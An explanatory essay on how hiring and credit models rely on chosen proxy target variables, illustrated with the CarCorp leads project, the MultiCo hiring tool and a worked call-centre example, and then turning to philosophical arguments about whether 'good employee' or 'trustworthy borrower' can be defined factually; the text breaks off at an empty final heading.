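# Subjective target variables in hiring and credit models, and why their labels look objective

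## What does a model predict when it is said to find good applicants or creditworthy borrowers?

Employers and lenders use predictive models to sort people they know little about. An employer may score a thousand applications with a program, then interview the fifty people with the highest scores. A bank may reject every loan application below a certain score. The program in each case predicts one recorded outcome, such as how much an applicant will sell or whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind on payments. People tend to say that it finds the best applicants or the creditworthy borrowers, but someone at the employer, the bank or the software vendor chose the outcome it predicts to stand for "good".

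### Learning from past cases

People were using past records to predict unknown outcomes long before computers. In 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley used a pastor's records of births and deaths in Breslau to make a table of how many of the city's people were alive at each age. From the table he could estimate the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year, and use those odds to price a life annuity, which pays its owner a yearly sum until death. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a textbook on machine learning, uses the story to show that prediction needs no theory of why things happen. Unknown outcomes often follow patterns in past ones, and Halley needed only those patterns to price annuities.

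Hiring and credit models mostly rely on supervised learning, which starts from past cases. Each case has features, which are the inputs (such as years of experience, income or the words on a CV), and a label, which is the recorded value of the outcome to predict. That outcome is the target variable. If the target variable is "months in the job", one former employee's label might be 14. A fitting procedure then looks for a rule that predicts the labels from the features with as little error as possible. An early machine of this kind, Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957, sorted images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. It adjusted the weights whenever it put an example in the wrong class. Today's methods are far more elaborate, but someone still has to supply the labels.

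Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, explains the procedure with a spam filter. People mark e-mails as "spam" or "non-spam". The computer finds which characteristics go with the "spam" mark, perhaps a phrase like "magic weight loss pill" or certain sending addresses, and the filter applies those correlations to new mail. A hiring model works the same way. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, give a simplified example in which a committee has each applicant's college grades and interview score. The label for each past hire could be the average performance review after two years. The committee fits a linear formula to the past hires, applies it to the new applicants and sets a cutoff according to how many people it wants.

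A common procedure takes the features x and label y of each past case and picks the rule f that makes the sum of (y − f(x))² over all cases as small as possible. Given enough cases, and enough freedom in the shape of f, f(x) approaches the average label of past people with features x. The committee's formula is fitted to review scores, with no separate measure of merit, so if it gives a new applicant 4.1, that means roughly that past hires with similar grades and interviews went on to get reviews averaging 4.1.

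### The quality and its stand-in

Merit and creditworthiness are constructs, qualities that people care about but cannot observe directly. Where the phrase "trustworthy creditor" occurs, it means the borrower being judged, although a creditor is actually the lender. Operationalising a construct means choosing something recordable to stand for it. These terms come from the social sciences, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied this language of measurement to fairness in computing. A proxy label is a label that stands in for a construct and can diverge from it.

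Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe an employer who wants personable sales staff. Being personable is hard to define or measure, while sales figures are already easy to monitor, so the employer defines a "good" employee as the one with the highest predicted sales. This turns the problem of hiring into one of predicting sales figures. Guerdan (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, gives the "authenticity" of student writing and a patient's "healthcare need" as other examples of concepts that data scientists have to turn into a target variable.

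Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call the resulting problem "target-construct mismatch". A line of algebra shows why it matters more than ordinary error. Suppose for the moment that each person has a true amount of the quality, q, on the same scale as the label. Then, among people with the same features x:

average of y = average of q + average of (y − q)

A model fitted to a label y estimates the average of y for people with recorded features x, even when y is only a stand-in for some quality q. If the gap y − q averages out to zero at every x, the label is merely noisy, and with enough cases the scores still come out right. If the gap is the same for everyone, the scores are off but the ranking is still correct. If the average gap varies with x, say because managers give graduates of certain colleges harsher reviews for the same work, the model carries that harshness into each new decision.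 Collecting more cases of the same kind only makes the estimate of the biased average more precise. Barocas and colleagues single out the target variable because a bias in its definition is guaranteed to bias the predictions relative to the construct, while a flaw in some other attribute need not.

Testing the model in the usual way will not reveal the problem. Developers hold back some past cases, let the model guess their labels and count how often it guesses right. The labels serve as ground truth, meaning that developers train and score the model against them whether or not they are true. But the same process normally produced the labels in the held-back cases too. Passi and Barocas give the example of police data, which record arrests, a racially skewed sample of crimes. A model that predicts arrests well will look accurate when tested on more arrest data. When the training and test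 cases share the same mislabelling, they write, there is no way to know when the model is making mistakes. An accuracy of 90 per cent therefore means only that the model's guesses matched 90 per cent of the held-back labels.

### Proxy labels and proxy features

The word "proxy" has a second use in this field, and the two are easy to confuse. A proxy feature is an input that carries information about a protected trait. For example, a postcode can reveal a good deal about race where neighbourhoods are segregated, so leaving race out of the data does not keep it out of the model. A proxy label is what the model predicts, rather than an input.

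Evolv, a company that sold software to employers with high staff turnover, built a tool to estimate which workers would leave. Barocas and Selbst (2015) report in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, a statement to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, that one of the best predictors was the distance between a worker's home and workplace. Evolv knew that this distance could track race and dropped it from the inputs. Removing this proxy feature did not change the target variable, so an employer who hired on the tool's estimates would still have defined a good applicant as one who was unlikely to quit.

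The label itself can also reflect how far people live from work. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that counts an employee as good if they are rarely late. Suppose poorer people seldom live in the city centre, so they have longer journeys and are delayed more often by traffic jams and public transport failures. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, they will be labelled good less often, even if they do better work in other respects. Removing addresses from the features would not fix this, because the longer journeys have already affected the lateness records that determine the labels.

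### Why "good employee" is harder than spam

The best-known statement of the problem is *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014; final version in the California Law Review, 2016). It goes step by step through data mining, the search for useful statistical patterns in large sets of records, to find where discrimination can enter without anyone intending it. This can happen before any data come in, when someone decides what the model should predict. A computer needs a question about the value of a measurable variable, so someone has to use judgement to translate a request like "find us good people" into one. Several translations are usually defensible, but they won't all affect protected groups equally, so the choice of definition can disadvantage a group even if every later step is flawless.

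Barocas and Selbst consider the definitions of some prediction targets, such as spam and fraud, mostly uncontroversial. Two strangers sorting the same inbox would produce much the same labels. But managers sorting the same staff into good and bad might disagree, because one may count sales and another punctuality, without either making a mistake that the other could point to. *Fairness and Machine Learning* describes creditworthiness as a construct that arose from the problem of lending successfully, and *Credit scoring with uncertain class definitions* (1999) had already found "an element of arbitrariness" in the usual definitions of a good customer.

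The difference between "spam" and "good employee" as targets is one of degree. Barocas and colleagues, crediting the statistician David Hand, note that people often need discretion to specify and identify examples of even seemingly objective targets. Readers disagree, for instance, about whether some newsletters are spam. But they agree on most cases of spam, whereas it is hard to say which employees people would agree are good.

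Barocas and Selbst testified to the commission in 2015 that data mining "does not offer objective assessments of 'good'" but estimates whatever someone has subjectively defined as good. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that somebody has to label past employees in the training data as "good" or "bad" before the algorithm can start, and that these labels in effect define what a good employee is.

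A firm that depends on sales may choose applicants by their expected sales, and may say so. Passi and Barocas accept that a target can be rational and defensible even if it is unevenly distributed across the population. Calling a target "subjective" here means that someone chose it and that a reasonable person in the same position could have chosen differently, not that the choice was baseless. But the employer cannot cite the model's accuracy as a reason for choosing the target, because accuracy is measured against the target after it has been chosen.

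Having to choose a prediction target has some benefit, because the target must be written down, which gives people something definite to argue about. When a committee weighs applications by discussion, its goals often stay unspoken. *Fairness and Machine Learning* cites a study by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang of the rules US housing authorities use to allocate assistance. The authorities placed veterans above households with especially heavy rents, and the reasons rarely appeared in the deliberations. Barocas and Selbst argue that because the definition of the target is open, designers can and should consider from the outset how it is likely to affect protected groups.

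Later work has tried to show how much the choice of target affects a model's decisions. *FairTargetSim* (2024) presents an interactive simulator that uses hiring as its case study. It builds one model for each of two definitions of a good employee and shows how the models differ in fairness and performance. Its intended users include hiring managers and executives, who often do not know that anyone chose a definition. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) analyses the choice mathematically. Researchers already knew that many different models can predict one target about equally well while disagreeing about individuals. If there are also many reasonable targets, the set of acceptable models grows to include those that predict any one of them, or some combination, well. The decision about an applicant can then depend on which model the organisation happens to pick.

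### Five call-centre workers

In this invented example, each of the five people stands for a few thousand, because five are far too few to fit a real model. A call centre has the following records.

| Worker | Calls resolved per day | Supervisor's rating (out of 5) | Months in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 36 | 4.5 | 9 |
| C | 30 | 5 | 14 |
| D | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| E | 22 | 3.5 | 26 |

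The best two workers are A and B by calls, C and B by rating, and D and E by length of stay. Calls and length of stay rank the five workers in almost opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.9, where −1 would be an exact reversal. If a company fits a model to one of these columns to find applicants who resemble its best workers, the "ideal applicant" will depend on which column it chose, even if every number in the table is correct.

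Suppose the model's only feature is how far a person lives from the office. D and E live within walking distance, and the other three workers live an hour away. For an applicant, F, who lives around the corner, the fitted rule predicts the average label of past workers who also lived nearby. If the target variable is calls, F's prediction is 25 a day, against 35.3 for someone who lives an hour away, and F ranks at the bottom. If the target is months in the job, the same applicant's prediction is 28, against 9.3, and F ranks at the top.

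Someone must also choose a cutoff. C is a good employee if "good" means staying at least a year, but a bad one if it means staying at least two. With the two-year cutoff, the model will count C's distinctive traits against applicants who share them.

The company could try to avoid choosing by combining all three columns. If it ranks the workers from 1 (best) to 5 on each measure and adds up the ranks, C has the best total with 7, followed by B with 8, and A, D and E with 10 each. If it counts length of stay twice because replacing staff is expensive, C has 10, D has 11, B and E have 12, and A has 15. D, who has the lowest supervisor rating, now replaces B in the top two. The records don't show which weighting is right, so someone at the company has to decide how many extra calls per day are worth one more month of service.

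## How does an organisation turn a vague aim into a label?

The call centre in the example only needed to pick one of three existing columns of numbers. Most organisations start with an undefined aim and records kept for another purpose. The first step of CRISP-DM, the most widely adopted guide to running a data-mining project, includes turning a business aim into a prediction problem. Passi and Barocas, who studied how one company did this, point out that CRISP-DM gives very little guidance on how to do it.

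### From good leads to a credit score of 500

One of the two researchers worked from June to November 2017 as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector. The fieldwork included more than 50 interviews and produced 400 pages of notes. DataVector's data science team, which had eight to eleven members, worked on projects for the businesses the company owned. One of these, CarCorp (also a pseudonym), collected the details of people who wanted to buy a car on credit but had low credit scores (300 to 600) or hardly any credit history. It sold these details, called leads, to car dealers.

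CarCorp's project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some staff thought quality depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and from there they narrowed quality to "financeability", or how likely the person was to buy a car or be able to finance one. But dealers had different approval procedures, and one might finance a person whom another would turn away. The teams therefore defined a good lead separately for each dealer, as someone that dealer would finance. The model would match people with the dealers most likely to approve them.

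To learn this, a model needs records of whom each dealer approved. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers reported their decisions, because they had little to gain from it. The data scientists concluded that there were too few approvals to learn from and told the business team to invest in collecting more. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something in the existing data that could replace the dealers' decisions.

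Credit scores were the obvious candidate because dealers rely on them heavily, and CarCorp's predictions of financeability had improved when analysts added approximate scores to the inputs. US law prevented the company from getting a person's exact score without consent, and people had no reason to consent, since CarCorp did not lend money. It used score ranges from affiliates and other firms instead, but had these for only about 10 per cent of its leads. Its analysts had found it difficult to predict the range for the other 90 per cent with traditional statistics, but the business team hoped that machine learning could do it, so the credit score went from being an input to being the target variable.

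The suppliers' score ranges overlapped, so they could not be used directly as labels. One supplier might put a person with a score of 490 in the range 476–525, and another might put the same person in 451–500. Market research, and to some extent word of mouth in the business, indicated that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. The analysts therefore made the target variable whether a person's credit score was above 500. Most of the overlaps then no longer mattered, because ranges such as 376–425 and 401–450 were both below 500.

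The range 476–525 contained people on both sides of the line, and a great many leads fell into it. On those leads, the data scientist's models did slightly better than a coin flip at best. Free tax data for each zip code did not help. Data from the credit bureau Experian might have helped, but the data scientist could not tell without buying it, and the team decided not to. Two months later the company halted the project.

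Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. Such a chain can be much weaker than any of its links. Suppose that a lead's quality has a correlation of a = 0.8 with dealers' decisions, and that dealers' decisions have a correlation of b = 0.7 with a score above 500 (the figures are invented). If the errors in the two links are unrelated, the correlation between quality and the score is a × b = 0.56. If they are related, it can lie anywhere within

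ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

which here means between 0.13 and 0.99. CarCorp could not have found out where in that range it was, because it had no measure of quality apart from the stand-ins.

Afterwards the data scientist blamed the data, while a business analyst blamed the nature of the problem. The analyst said that people with good credit are much alike, but that bad credit has thousands of causes, such as divorce or gambling, and most of them are not in the data. Passi and Barocas notice that this explains why it is hard to tell scores above 500 from scores below it, but not why it is hard to recognise a good lead, which was the original question. The analyst had come to see the project in terms of a threshold that the team had adopted a few months earlier as a workaround.

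The two formulations would have treated borrowers differently. Matching would have given almost everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would also have repeated the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. Under the 500 rule, people below the line might never have reached a dealer, even if dealers had financed people like them before. But the rule might also have led dealers to consider people they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is clearly fairer, because the answer depends on whether one cares more about borrowers' chances of a loan or about weakening the dealers' existing biases.

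Nobody at CarCorp discussed this. Each change was a sensible response to a practical obstacle, such as missing approvals or incompatible ranges, and the effects on borrowers were a side effect. CarCorp's stated aim stayed the same throughout. In other cases, the aim itself is objectionable. Some US colleges, for example, predict how big a discount each applicant needs so that they can split one poor student's full scholarship among four richer students who will pay the rest. The CarCorp case is a single project that never went into use, but the researchers saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the company.

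### A hiring tool modelled on top performers

*Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019) describes a hiring project that got much further. The researchers spent seven months in the human resources (HR) department of "MultiCo", a multinational consumer-goods company in Europe, and sat in on 110 meetings and 27 selection events. More than 10,000 people a year applied for the company's 100 trainee posts.

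The HR team wanted a fair hiring process, mainly meaning one free of managers' personal biases. It already withheld CVs from the managers who assessed candidates, and it pressed them for reasons when they rejected someone for "lack of culture fit". It then found a vendor that promised to "eliminate bias" and used games and video interviews to assess over 150 skills and traits.

To build the model, the company used performance appraisals to pick examples of good employees. In autumn 2017 HR asked 40 employees with top appraisal scores, along with more than 350 trainee candidates, to play the games and record interviews. An in-house team of data scientists built an algorithm that extracted the top performers' traits and checked new applicants against those traits. Each applicant got a "match percentage", and the company took a score of 95 as a sign that the person would very probably succeed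 there.

HR wanted to reduce the influence of managers' opinions on hiring. But appraisal scores are usually managers' opinions too, so by using the tool HR may have made those opinions the standard for everyone else. The group was also small for the number of traits. Even if the company had picked 40 employees at random, chance alone would produce differences from other staff on about seven or eight of the 150 traits at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

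The pilot seemed to confirm that the old process was biased. Assessors tended to choose extraverted candidates, while the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. HR managers concluded that the company was not always assessing people on what made them successful, and they raised the result at every final selection panel. Their conclusion follows if appraisal scores identify the people who do the job best. Otherwise, the pilot may only have shown that assessors and appraisers like different personalities.

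The tool went live in summer 2018 for all the company's European trainee programmes. Recruiters were to reject everyone whose score on the games fell below a fixed threshold. HR staff judged the video interviews themselves because they did not yet consider the algorithm's recommendations on those interviews reliable. Managers still made the final choice.

Recruiters did not keep to the fixed threshold. The management programme in Germany had so many applicants that recruiters could insist on at least 85 per cent, but the supply programme in the UK could not be so selective. Recruiters also let through people who had narrowly missed the threshold, and the HR manager worried that this made the process inconsistent. The definition of a good applicant had not changed, but the score needed to pass now depended on how many other people had applied.

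One sales manager was furious at being unable to hire an intern who had done well in the job but scored 30 per cent. Other managers thought that hiring by a single profile amounted to "cloning people", and several began to look for qualities that the tool did not measure.

In spring 2019 the data scientists presented figures showing that human assessors had rejected applicants with match scores of 92 per cent. The HR manager asked whether the tool worked, and the manager of the data team asked whether the human assessment did. Van den Broek and colleagues report no resolution, and it is hard to see how there could have been one. The company had two conflicting measures of a good applicant and no third to compare them with. The rejected applicants never did the job, so nobody could find out how well they would have done it. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are known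 only for the people an organisation accepted.

The fieldwork seems to have continued after this. Van den Broek's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (2022), draws on three years with a vendor of hiring software and its main client. *AI and fairness*, Umeå University's announcement of a 2023 lecture by van den Broek, describes a three-year study of what is probably the same company. The HR department there responded to the tensions by redesigning the tool but kept the automation. CarCorp had gone through several definitions before anyone could use a model, whereas at MultiCo the serious arguments about the definition started once the model was rejecting people.

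### Five kinds of label

Labels in hiring and credit can be divided into five kinds, according to where they come from. The tutor and flight attendant examples in the table are from *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). The last example is invented.

| Kind of label | Example | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | Which buyers a car dealer agreed to finance | The dealer would probably have said yes |
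| Human ratings | A tutor's average rating from clients | Clients would probably rate this person highly |
| Recorded outcomes cut at a threshold | Whether a flight attendant stayed for a year | The person will probably stay at least a year |
| Resemblance to current staff | MultiCo's match percentage | The person's game results are like those of 40 employees |
| Criteria written into a prompt | An instruction to a language model to score CVs for "initiative" | The CV fits the model's reading of "initiative" |

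Past decisions are often the easiest labels to get, because organisations tend to keep records of them anyway. But a record of a decision doesn't show whether it was right. If a dealer turned down a thousand people who would have repaid, all thousand are in the data as bad leads.

Ratings at least concern people who have done the work, but they depend on who gives them and what that person notices. Wang and colleagues mention that students' ratings of instructors are notoriously biased, which is a reason to be careful with ratings of tutors too.

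An outcome such as length of service does not depend on anyone's opinion in the same way, but the choice of cutoff does. With a one-year threshold, a flight attendant who leaves after a week gets the same label as one who leaves after eleven months, while two who leave a few days apart, on either side of the anniversary, get opposite labels. The model is then trained to distinguish the second pair but not the first.

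To label people by resemblance, an organisation needs only a group it regards as good. This makes the method attractive to a company with few records. But a trait can be common among the best staff only because it is common among all staff, perhaps because the company has always recruited from the same universities. To check, the company has to compare its top performers with its other employees, and even that comparison leaves out the people it never hired.

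Unlike the other methods, criteria in a prompt don't require past cases. The employer writes down what it wants, and a language model trained by someone else applies the description to each CV. The employer still has to define the label, and "initiative" is no easier to define in a prompt than in a spreadsheet. Part of the definition is now left to the model. The employer also has no held-back labels to check the scores against, unless someone creates them.

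Real systems often combine several kinds of label. MultiCo took the employees with the highest ratings and then measured resemblance to them. CarCorp's last label was whether a credit score was above or below 500. A credit score is the output of a model that a different company fitted to a different label, so CarCorp was trying to predict another model's prediction.

### Copying a judgement or predicting an outcome

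Wang and colleagues divide decision-making algorithms in another way. They imagine four methods a college could use for admissions. It could write a rule by hand, such as a minimum test score and at least one extracurricular activity. It could train a model on the past decisions of its admissions officers. It could rank high schools by how well their students are likely to do at college, and admit students from certain schools. Or it could predict each applicant's first-year grade average and admit those with the highest predictions.

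The second method automates judgement. The model learns whom the officers would have admitted, whatever their reasons. The authors call only the fourth method predictive optimisation, because it uses machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then bases a decision about that person on the prediction. They argue that developers should have to justify such systems before anyone uses them.

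The two methods can go wrong in different ways. According to Wang and colleagues, a model of past judgements inherits all the faults of human judgement except inconsistency. One of their examples is a medical image with a sign of disease that a computer could detect but doctors can't see. If doctors supply the labels, they mark that patient as healthy, and the model learns to call similar patients healthy too. If the label instead records whether the patient later became ill, the model can learn something the doctors didn't know. Similarly, a lender that uses repayment as its label could discover that its loan officers had been wrong about a whole class of borrowers, provided they had lent to some of them.

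Outcomes have a real advantage over decisions as labels, but the advantage shrinks when the outcome is itself somebody's opinion. A model that predicts a supervisor's rating after one year meets the definition of predictive optimisation, because the rating lies in the future when the company hires, but the model is still predicting a judgement. First-year grades are partly judgements too, since teachers give them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries of predictive optimisation can blur in practice. For hiring, it may be more useful to ask how much the label depends on the person who recorded it.

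Even a well-defined outcome may be too rare or too slow to use. The same authors imagine a US state that abolishes the minimum driving age and licenses teenagers according to their predicted risk of an accident. Accidents are uncommon, so the developers use speeding violations as a stand-in, though the state still believes it is predicting accidents. A violation gets into the records only if someone catches the driver, so the label depends partly on where the police watch the roads.

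People with technical training find these distinctions hard too. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) report a classroom exercise with 37 graduate students who had all taken at least one machine learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on how design choices can cause harm, the students formed teams and described a prediction task in a field of their choice. The finance team described its task as assessing people's creditworthiness, which is an aim and not yet a target variable. In the organ transplant team, some members described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, and others as predicting who would receive one at a given hospital. A hospital's records can supply labels only for the second task. The exercise was short and the group small, so it doesn't show how often professionals make the same mistake, though the researchers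 say it fits their experience of working with practitioners.

### A bank account in place of a repayment record

Sometimes the data contain no outcome that resembles the one a lender cares about. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire faced this problem in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (August 2026). They had built a credit-scoring method that combines a simple formula with a more opaque correction, and they wanted to know whether the correction influenced some groups' scores more than others'. For East Africa, they used household surveys of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The data did not show whether anyone had repaid a loan, so they labelled people by whether they had an account at a formal financial institution, as 14 per cent did.

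The paper gives three reasons for using bank-account ownership as the label. First, it argues that in these countries, having an account separates the people a regulated lender can score from credit-bureau data from those it cannot, so the label stands for an earlier decision about whom to consider for a loan at all. Second, its authors know of no public African dataset on loan defaults that covers gender, education, country and urban or rural residence as well as this one does. Third, the method needs a yes-or-no label and some protected attributes, and it works the same way whatever the label means.

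The last point is true, and it is enough if the aim is to show that the method runs. It does not turn the results into findings about credit risk. Kanziga and colleagues accept this, and warn that the gaps they found between groups might be larger or smaller if the label were default. They consider a second limit more serious. Whether someone has an account depends partly on where banks have opened branches and what identity checks they require, while only people who have already received a loan can default. A villager without an account may just live far from a bank. They therefore say that readers should treat the analysis as an audit of the "eligibility gate", not as a substitute for an audit of default risk. They had planned to check real loan outcomes from the lending platform Kiva, but cut this first when time ran short.

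The results show how much the label matters. The model predicted that people with primary schooling or less would have an account at 2.5 per cent of the rate for people with more schooling. The predicted rate for rural respondents was 31 per cent of the urban rate. The paper attributes most of this to existing inequality in access to banks, which is plausible. But if a lender used the same model as a credit score, it would mark people down because banks had not reached them.

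The paper also reverts to the original meaning of "default". Its main results include those for a standard set of Taiwanese credit-card data, in which a label of 1 means that the person defaulted, whereas in the East African data it means that the person has a bank account. One table lists both under the heading "Default rate", with 69.5 per cent for a group of Taiwanese cardholders and 53.8 per cent for a group of East Africans, and the text calls both groups borrowers. A reader who looked only at the table would conclude that more than half of the East Africans in that group had failed to repay their loans, when the figure is the share who had a bank account.

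## Is there a fact about who is the ideal applicant or a trustworthy borrower?

The East African surveys lacked loan repayment records. Whether a borrower repaid a loan is a definite fact, and researchers who had those records would not have needed bank accounts as a label. It is harder to say what record would identify the ideal applicant. When critics say that a label "isn't the real thing", they may mean that it mismeasures something real, or that there is nothing to measure until someone decides what to value.

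### Mismeasurement and value choice

Suppose a company labels its sales staff by how much they sell (the figures here are invented). Ana sells 50 units a month in a rich district, and Ben sells 40 in a poor one. Other staff averaged 55 in Ana's district and 32 in Ben's, so Ben is probably the better seller. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, notes that psychologists have long criticised sales and production records because they partly reflect working conditions that the worker can't control. The company could correct for this with better data, either by adjusting for the district or by having Ana and Ben swap places for a year.

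Carla sells only 35 units in an average district because she tells customers when a cheaper product would do. The company could find out exactly how many sales it loses this way, how much the customers save and how many of them come back. It would still have to decide whether a customer's savings count in Carla's favour. Collecting more records wouldn't settle that, so a critic should ask the company for its reasons.

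The two complaints are easy to confuse. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that a model's output, or target, variable stands in for a "normative fact", roughly a fact about what is good or deserved. One of Cofone's examples is "good employee", but the longest concerns courts that want to know who will commit another crime and use models that predict who will be arrested again. Some criminologists estimate that Black suspects are more than twice as likely to be arrested as white suspects, which skews the records. Yet whether someone commits another crime is an ordinary fact, even if nobody learns it. Better data on offending would therefore help the courts, but better data would not help the company decide about Carla.

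### The argument for value-dependence

The argument that no label for "trustworthy" or "ideal" can be purely factual has four premises.

The terms "ideal applicant" and "trustworthy borrower" evaluate people as well as describing them. Philosophers call concepts that do both thick, a term that comes from Bernard Williams's book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts them with thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong", which give little description. An act can be wrong in many ways, but it is selfish only if the person put their own interests first to some degree. Williams described thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". "Trustworthy" is both, since it applies only to people who keep their commitments and gives a lender a reason to lend. "Ideal applicant" is closer to "good knife",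 which means good in some respect that the speaker has in mind.

The second premise is that a person can accept a description but reject the evaluation attached to it. People who agree that something is an overt sexual display may still refuse to call it lewd because they reject the sexual morality behind the word. Similarly, industriousness seems to be a virtue only within an outlook such as the Protestant work ethic. A borrower could admit to three late payments but deny being untrustworthy.

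This premise is disputed. Philippa Foot argued that anyone who grants that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also grant that it is rude, so the facts settle whether some thick words apply. Philosophers also disagree about whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be separated. R. M. Hare thought they could, in which case a lender could list the behaviour it wants and say separately that it values that behaviour. John McDowell argued that an outsider who didn't understand a community's values could not predict which new cases its members would apply the word to. If McDowell is right, no value-free list of behaviour will match "trustworthy" for long, which is a problem for a model that has to score new borrowers.

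The third premise is that the quality has several parts, which reasonable people weigh differently. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges, where the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction and another for spin, though every throw needs some of each. Each team's supporters call their own side the true champions and give good reasons, and no argument can end the dispute. Gallie calls a concept essentially contested if it is used to praise an achievement with several parts, people can rank those parts differently, new circumstances can change what counts as doing well, and each side knows that others contest its use of the word.

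Gallie considers the objection that the teams have different aims and have confused fast bowling with straight bowling. He answers that they all took their style from the same admired model, a past team or tradition that they agree played the right way, and that each is trying to live up to it. This limits how far the idea applies to hiring. A bank that wants careful cashiers and a shop that wants lively sales staff are not disagreeing. But managers in one company who fill the same post, admire the same former colleague and disagree about what made that person good are in much the same position as Gallie's supporters.

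The last premise is that a label has to adopt one weighting, so any finding based on it depends on a value judgement. Alexandrova (2018), in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls such findings mixed claims. A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement. One of Alexandrova's examples is that long commutes correlate with lower well-being. "People who live near the office make better employees" has the same form. Someone has to decide what "better" means before the data can show the claim to be false.

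Alexandrova wants to keep mixed claims and doesn't conclude that they are unscientific, but she warns of two dangers. Researchers may impose a definition that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may fail to notice that they have made a value judgement. A UK Treasury economist illustrated the second danger by insisting that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means".

### The general factor of job performance

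Many work psychologists would say this overstates the disagreement. If the fastest employees also tend to be the most careful and helpful, it hardly matters how an employer weighs speed against care.

A good deal of evidence supports this. *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance* (Viswesvaran and Ones, 2000) describes an earlier project that collected 486 measures of job performance from published articles and sorted them into ten dimensions, such as effort, quality and leadership. Across more than 300 studies, the dimensions were positively correlated and shared over half of their variance. Psychologists call what they share a general factor, and this one is about as large as the one in tests of cognitive ability.

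Part of the overlap comes from halo, the tendency of a rater's overall impression to influence each separate rating. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, estimated that halo inflated the correlations by 33 per cent when supervisors did the rating and by 63 per cent when colleagues did. After they corrected for halo and three other sources of error, the general factor still accounted for 60 per cent of the variance. According to *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, the same analysis gave only 27.4 per cent for the uncorrected correlations between raters.

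Even if 60 per cent is right, the choice of label still matters in some cases. If all the dimensions share the factor equally, any two of them have a correlation of about 0.6. Suppose one employer counts speed twice as heavily as care, and another does the reverse. Their overall scores then have a correlation of

(4 + 5 × 0.6) / (5 + 4 × 0.6) = 0.95

and they will mostly agree about whom to hire. But if one employer uses only speed and the other only care, and scores follow a bell curve, just 39 per cent of the top tenth on one measure will be in the top tenth on the other. The general factor is thus a good answer to people who quarrel over modest differences in weighting. It is a weaker defence of a model with a single narrow label, such as calls per day.

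Viswesvaran and Ones also object to the view that job performance is partly a social construction, so that disagreement between raters need not be error. They argue that without consistent measurement there could be no valid selection or basis for merit pay, and work psychology would collapse as a science. This shows how much depends on consistency, but it can't show that raters who disagree are measuring the same thing. Even perfect consistency wouldn't explain why these measures count as performance. They define performance as what employees do or bring about that contributes to the organisation's goals, so they too start from a purpose that somebody has set.

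### Good for a purpose

Other defenders of such labels accept that "good" means nothing until someone says what for, but hold that once an employer or lender has specified the purpose, whether someone is good for that purpose is a matter of fact. Campbell and Wiernik (2015), in *The Modeling and Assessment of Work Performance*, report a consensus that performance consists of actions that contribute to the organisation's goals. Someone has to identify those actions, and a goal such as "making a profit" is too general to show which ones matter. Gottfredson likewise separates what a measure captures from whether that serves the organisation's goals, and regards the choice of measure as ultimately a judgement about what the organisation values.

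In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill held that science can show which means serve a given end, but not whether the end is worth pursuing. In 1961 Ernest Nagel argued that social scientists could keep their own values out of such claims. Alexandrova expresses Nagel's idea with the formula "If T is operationalised as O, then C". For example, if a good borrower (T) is defined as one who never falls 90 days behind (O), then people with steady jobs are more often good borrowers (C). Someone who thinks the definition is absurd can still check whether the whole sentence is true.

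Alexandrova objects that this only moves the value judgement, because someone still has to choose O. Researchers can't just adopt the community's definition, since its members disagree, and they can't test every proposed definition. They also shouldn't leave the choice to philosophers or voters, because researchers learn about values from their own findings. Developmental psychologists, for instance, came to see attachment as crucial to a child's well-being after studying orphans in institutions.

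Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, answers each point. Researchers can report how many people hold each definition, or pick one because nobody has studied it yet. Whoever is in charge of the values can ask the researchers what they have learned. Peters argues that as long as the definitions stay explicit, the findings hold whether or not the researchers endorse the values behind them.

I think Peters has the better of this as far as research goes.

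A researcher can say who the ideal applicant would be if a given definition were right, without endorsing it, but an employer who rejects an applicant under that definition is treating it as the right one to act on.

### A slow nurse and a late payer

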